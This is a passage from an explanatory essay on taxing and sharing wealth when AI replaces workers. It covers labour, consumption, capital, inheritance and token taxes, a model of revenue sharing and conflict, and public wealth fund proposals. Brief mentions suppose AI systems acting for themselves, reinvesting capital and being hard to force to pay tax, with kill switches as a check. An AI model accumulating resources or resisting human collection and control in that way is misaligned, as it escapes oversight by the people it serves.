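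maximum revenue / output = (1 − α) / (1 + ε(1 − α))

Here α is the capital share and ε measures how strongly people's hours respond to take-home pay. If ε is 0.5, a 10% cut in take-home pay reduces hours by about 5%, and the formula gives these limits:

| Capital share | Most that a labour tax could raise |
|---|---|
| 40% | 46% of output |
| 70% | 26% of output |
| 95% | 5% of output |

All American taxes now raise about 25% of output. In Albrecht's middle case, where capital's share is 70%, a labour tax could barely match that, and only at a rate of 87%. Korinek and Lockwood note that a smaller share of a much larger economy might still be a larger sum. In the toy economy, 5% of output would be 500, five times the country's original output.

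Korinek and Lockwood would next tax what people buy. Under a permanent 25% sales tax, someone with savings of 125 can buy goods worth 100, just as if the government had taken a fifth of the savings at the start. Waiting to spend brings no extra tax, so people have no reason to save less, whereas a tax on the returns to saving makes waiting less worthwhile. They therefore prefer a consumption tax when few people earn wages, though people can evade it, or avoid it by making things at home.

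A consumption tax can pay for a generous income without spreading ownership. Trammell and Patel point out that under a flat consumption tax with equal payments to everyone, capital would still become ever more concentrated, because big investors earn higher returns. An owner who kept reinvesting would pay almost no tax while gaining control of more machines. The tax might satisfy people who care only about income, but it would fail the decision test.

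It would also stop raising much money if owners, or AI systems acting for themselves, reinvested nearly everything. Korinek and Lockwood call this the second stage of the transition and argue that governments would then have to tax capital directly. Taxing more now would leave less capital to grow. In their simplest model, the best tax takes about 4% of the AI's capital each year, the same rate at which people discount the future. If people care more about keeping their living standards steady over time, and the capital would otherwise grow by 20% a year, the best rate is about 11%.

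Suppose the machines are worth 100 and grow to 120 in the first year. An 11% tax then raises 13.2 and a 4% tax only 4.8. But the machines grow faster under the 4% tax, so from the fifteenth year it raises more. However, the model assumes that a government can collect whatever it likes from an AI system that owns all the capital, and it would be very hard to force such a system to pay.

Trammell and Patel would tax large fortunes at higher rates than small ones, and they accept that this would slow growth more than it does today. At present, long-run growth comes mainly from better technology, so saving less makes a country poorer but doesn't permanently slow its growth. When machines can build more machines, growth depends on how much people reinvest, and a tax that discourages reinvestment slows growth for as long as the tax lasts. They would tax big inheritances especially heavily and subsidise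 small ones. About half of what people leave behind is money they would have spent if they had lived longer, so taxing inheritances should reduce saving by less than other capital taxes do.

Taxing land and minerals would not slow growth in this way, because a tax doesn't reduce the amount of land. But natural resources earn only about 5% of the world's income, which limits what a government can collect from them. In the toy economy, the tax would raise at most 500, five times as much as the 1% levy but far less than the 29% levy needed to restore the poorer half's old share.

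### Capital that moves and tokens that don't

Owners can respond to a capital tax by investing elsewhere, and Trammell and Patel expect automation to make this easier. Suppose an investor has equal amounts in two countries and one of them raises its tax. Her existing machines stay where they are, but she puts all her new money into the other country. If capital earns 5% a year, it takes around a decade for the low-tax country to have twice as much of her capital as the other. At 100% a year, it takes less than a year. Robot factories would need no local workforce, so companies could build them almost anywhere, perhaps even in international waters or in space.

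Governments have overcome this kind of problem before. In 2010 the United States threatened a 30% tax on payments to foreign banks that did not report their American customers, and Switzerland gave up its banking secrecy. But a tax haven that attracted most of the world's robot factories might outgrow the countries trying to punish it. Trammell and Patel hope that AI will make international agreements easier to monitor and enforce, though they call this hope tenuous.

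*Position* proposes a tax that companies could not escape by moving. At a rate of 10%, an AI company that sold a customer a dollar's worth of tokens would owe ten cents to the government of the customer's country. Countries without AI companies would therefore get some revenue too. The cloud companies that run the models would count and report the tokens. The tax would apply only to final customers' use, so that it did not discourage businesses from investing in AI.

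Companies could avoid the tax by running open models on their own computers, and researchers have not yet found a reliable way to count tokens without access to a model's inner workings. The United States has also threatened tariffs against countries that tax its digital companies. The tax would also raise less money as AI got cheaper. *Position* argues for taxing tokens rather than computing power because more efficient software would not reduce the bill, but that is true only if token prices stay the same. If competition halved the price, a 10% tax would raise half as much from the same use. Like any consumption tax, it would also miss machines that work mainly for other machines.

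Korinek and Lockwood see public shareholdings as insurance against misjudging AI's economic effects. If AI disappoints, the shares earn little, but most people still have wages to tax. If AI replaces workers, the shares should become valuable just as revenue from wage taxes collapses.

### Why a small share can be worse than none

New schemes often start small and grow as people come to trust them. Cordella and Onder (2020), in *Sharing Oil Rents and Political Violence*, show how starting small can backfire. In their model, a government holds an oil windfall that an opposition group might fight to seize. Giving the group money leaves less to fight over, but also helps it pay for a fight.

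A simplified example shows how these two effects work against each other. Suppose the windfall is 100, a rebellion costs 15, and the rebels have an even chance of winning whatever the government keeps. The rebels have no money except what the government shares.

| Amount shared | Can the group afford to fight? | Average gain from fighting, before the cost of 15 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No | 50 | No rebellion |
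| 20 | Yes | 40 | Rebellion |
| 80 | Yes | 10 | No rebellion |

A government that planned to reach 80 in small steps might start a war at 20. Cordella and Onder warn against gradualism for this reason in *Cash for peace*, a plainer account of the model published by Brookings. They also think paying people directly prevents conflict better than paying regional governments, because rebels find it hard to collect money from thousands of households. Sharing revenue with Aceh helped to end a long conflict in Indonesia in 2005, but after a 1991 reform in Colombia sent more money to local governments, guerrillas and paramilitaries seized some of it to pay for their operations.

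Local elections may reduce the danger. In *Cohesive Institutions and Political Violence*, Fetzer and Kyburz found a strong link between oil money and conflict in Nigerian districts while their local governments were unelected, and a much weaker link once those governments were elected.

An American who received $100 a year from an AI fund would be very unlikely to spend it on a rebellion, so the model is a poor guide to rich democracies. It is more useful for judging whether a ruler would keep sharing. Cordella and Onder find that, when the time came, a government would still want to make only some of the transfers that would be best for everyone if promised in advance. Some of the transfers it would still make avert conflict by strengthening repressive regimes. A government with an automated army would have little to fear even in the middle row of the table, so it would have no reason to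 move to the bottom row.

### Who would vote the public's shares?

OpenAI has proposed a Public Wealth Fund that would give every citizen a stake in AI, including people with no investments, according to Noema's *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age*. In July 2026 the company was discussing a donation of 1% to 5% of its shares with the White House, but they had not agreed on final terms, Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Proposes Handing Over Up To 5% Stake To US Government* reported. It was therefore undecided whether the public would get any votes. Even with votes, a 5% stake would give the public little control, because private owners would hold the other 95%.

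The shares might go into Trump accounts, the investment accounts for children that Congress created in 2025, according to Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026). Anthropic has proposed similar capital accounts for everyone, with priority for people whose jobs AI threatens. Both ideas are closer to UBC than to a state fund, but a child with a Trump account owns part of an index fund, and the fund's managers vote the shares.

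Senator Bernie Sanders's bill goes much further. It would make the largest AI companies give half their stock, in a one-time transfer, to a sovereign wealth fund. His office values that stock at $7 trillion in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*. Seven commissioners, nominated by the president and confirmed by the Senate, would manage the fund, according to Newsday. They would control half of each company's votes, Tom's Hardware reported, and the public would have as many board seats as the private owners. The bill's supporters say it could pay every American more than $1,000 a year.

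If half of these companies is worth $7 trillion, all of them are worth $14 trillion. The table assumes that every company takes part in each plan and that the shares pay out 5% of their value each year to 340 million Americans.

| Plan | Value of the public's shares per person | Payment per person each year | Public's share of the votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Donation of 1% | about $400 | about $20 | 1% at most |
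| Donation of 5% | about $2,000 | about $100 | 5% at most |
| Sanders's 50% | about $20,600 | about $1,000 | 50% |

Even Sanders's plan would pay only about a twelfth of Nayebi's $12,000 basic income until the companies became far more valuable. Paying 5% would also be hard early on. Zuckerman (2026), in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, notes that Anthropic and OpenAI are struggling to become profitable. A fund that sold shares to pay its dividends would lose the votes attached to those shares.

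With half the votes, the commissioners could block any shareholder decision, and with the support of a single private investor they could pass one. This is the only current plan that would give the public a real say in what AI companies build. The plan would also give a few officials power over both the government's AI policy and the companies subject to it. Tom's Hardware describes the commission as bipartisan, which would help as long as presidents and senators respected the arrangement. A president whose party controlled the Senate could still choose commissioners who put his interests first.

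Public shares could also weaken regulation. Zuckerman suggests that AI companies may want the government as a shareholder because it would then lose money by restricting them. Axios reported that during OpenAI's talks with the White House, officials there were also deciding when the company could widely release its most powerful models. Wilkins and Tucker (2026), in *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy*, reply that critics of government shareholdings overlook their "civic dividends". Any civic benefit would depend on who votes the shares and whether citizens can see those votes.

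Opponents of the Sanders bill say it would put American companies at a disadvantage and drive them abroad, according to Columbia Gorge News. A one-time tax in shares gives an existing company less reason to leave than a yearly tax does, because the public would keep its stake wherever the company went. But the one-time tax would give the founders of the next AI company a good reason to start it somewhere else. In a July survey, 69% of Americans supported a 50% transfer (Stanciuc, 2026, *69% of Americans back public ownership of big AI firms*). At that point, no one had spent hundreds of millions of dollars arguing against it, as billionaires later did in California.

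### How shared ownership could come undone

Handing out shares once would not keep ownership shared. Suppose citizens and private owners each hold half of all capital, all capital earns 10% a year, and the private owners reinvest all their earnings. If citizens spend everything they earn, their share falls to about 8% after 25 years. If they reinvest half, it falls to about 24%. Citizens who lived on their dividends could hardly avoid this decline, so the state would have to keep adding to their holdings. That would bring back the yearly capital tax, which slows growth.

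People could also sell their shares. Trammell and Patel suggest that the state might have to limit how fast people can spend their assets, because in an economy without wages, a family that sold everything could never earn it back. US law already stops people from borrowing against their future Social Security pensions. But such limits also give officials control over people's accounts, and the more the state restricts what people can do with their shares, the closer UBC comes to a state fund.

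Someone would also have to choose which shares to hand out. Patel asked what would happen if Anthropic became worthless and an unknown robotics company took over the economy, and Imas agreed that this was the main risk of UBC. A fund that bought a little of every company would be safer, but the fastest-growing AI firms are often private, so it might not be able to buy their shares until most of the gains had gone to others.

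Property rights also cannot protect people from the state that enforces them. Kuwait's government froze the bank accounts of some people whose citizenship it revoked, and an official could freeze a share account the same way. Holding some of the assets abroad, as Norway's fund does, would put them beyond the reach of a domestic ruler who ignored the law, but foreign governments could then freeze them.

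Kill switches are meant to deal with this weakness, because people could use them without asking a court. Trammell and Ho acknowledge that fitting critical infrastructure with ways to destroy it would be immensely risky. The threat of a mass shutdown would also weaken as growth sped up. If citizens destroyed a tenth of all machines, the remaining machines would take about two years to make up the loss in an economy growing by 5% a year, but only about two months in one that doubled every year. Citizens could do more by switching off something that owners cannot quickly replace, such as a power grid, but that would also cut power to their own hospitals.

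A ruler would find it easier to take back people's wealth from one fund under one ministry than from shares in millions of accounts, because taking the shares would require help from clerks at many banks and judges in many courts, who could refuse. That protection would disappear if software did their jobs.
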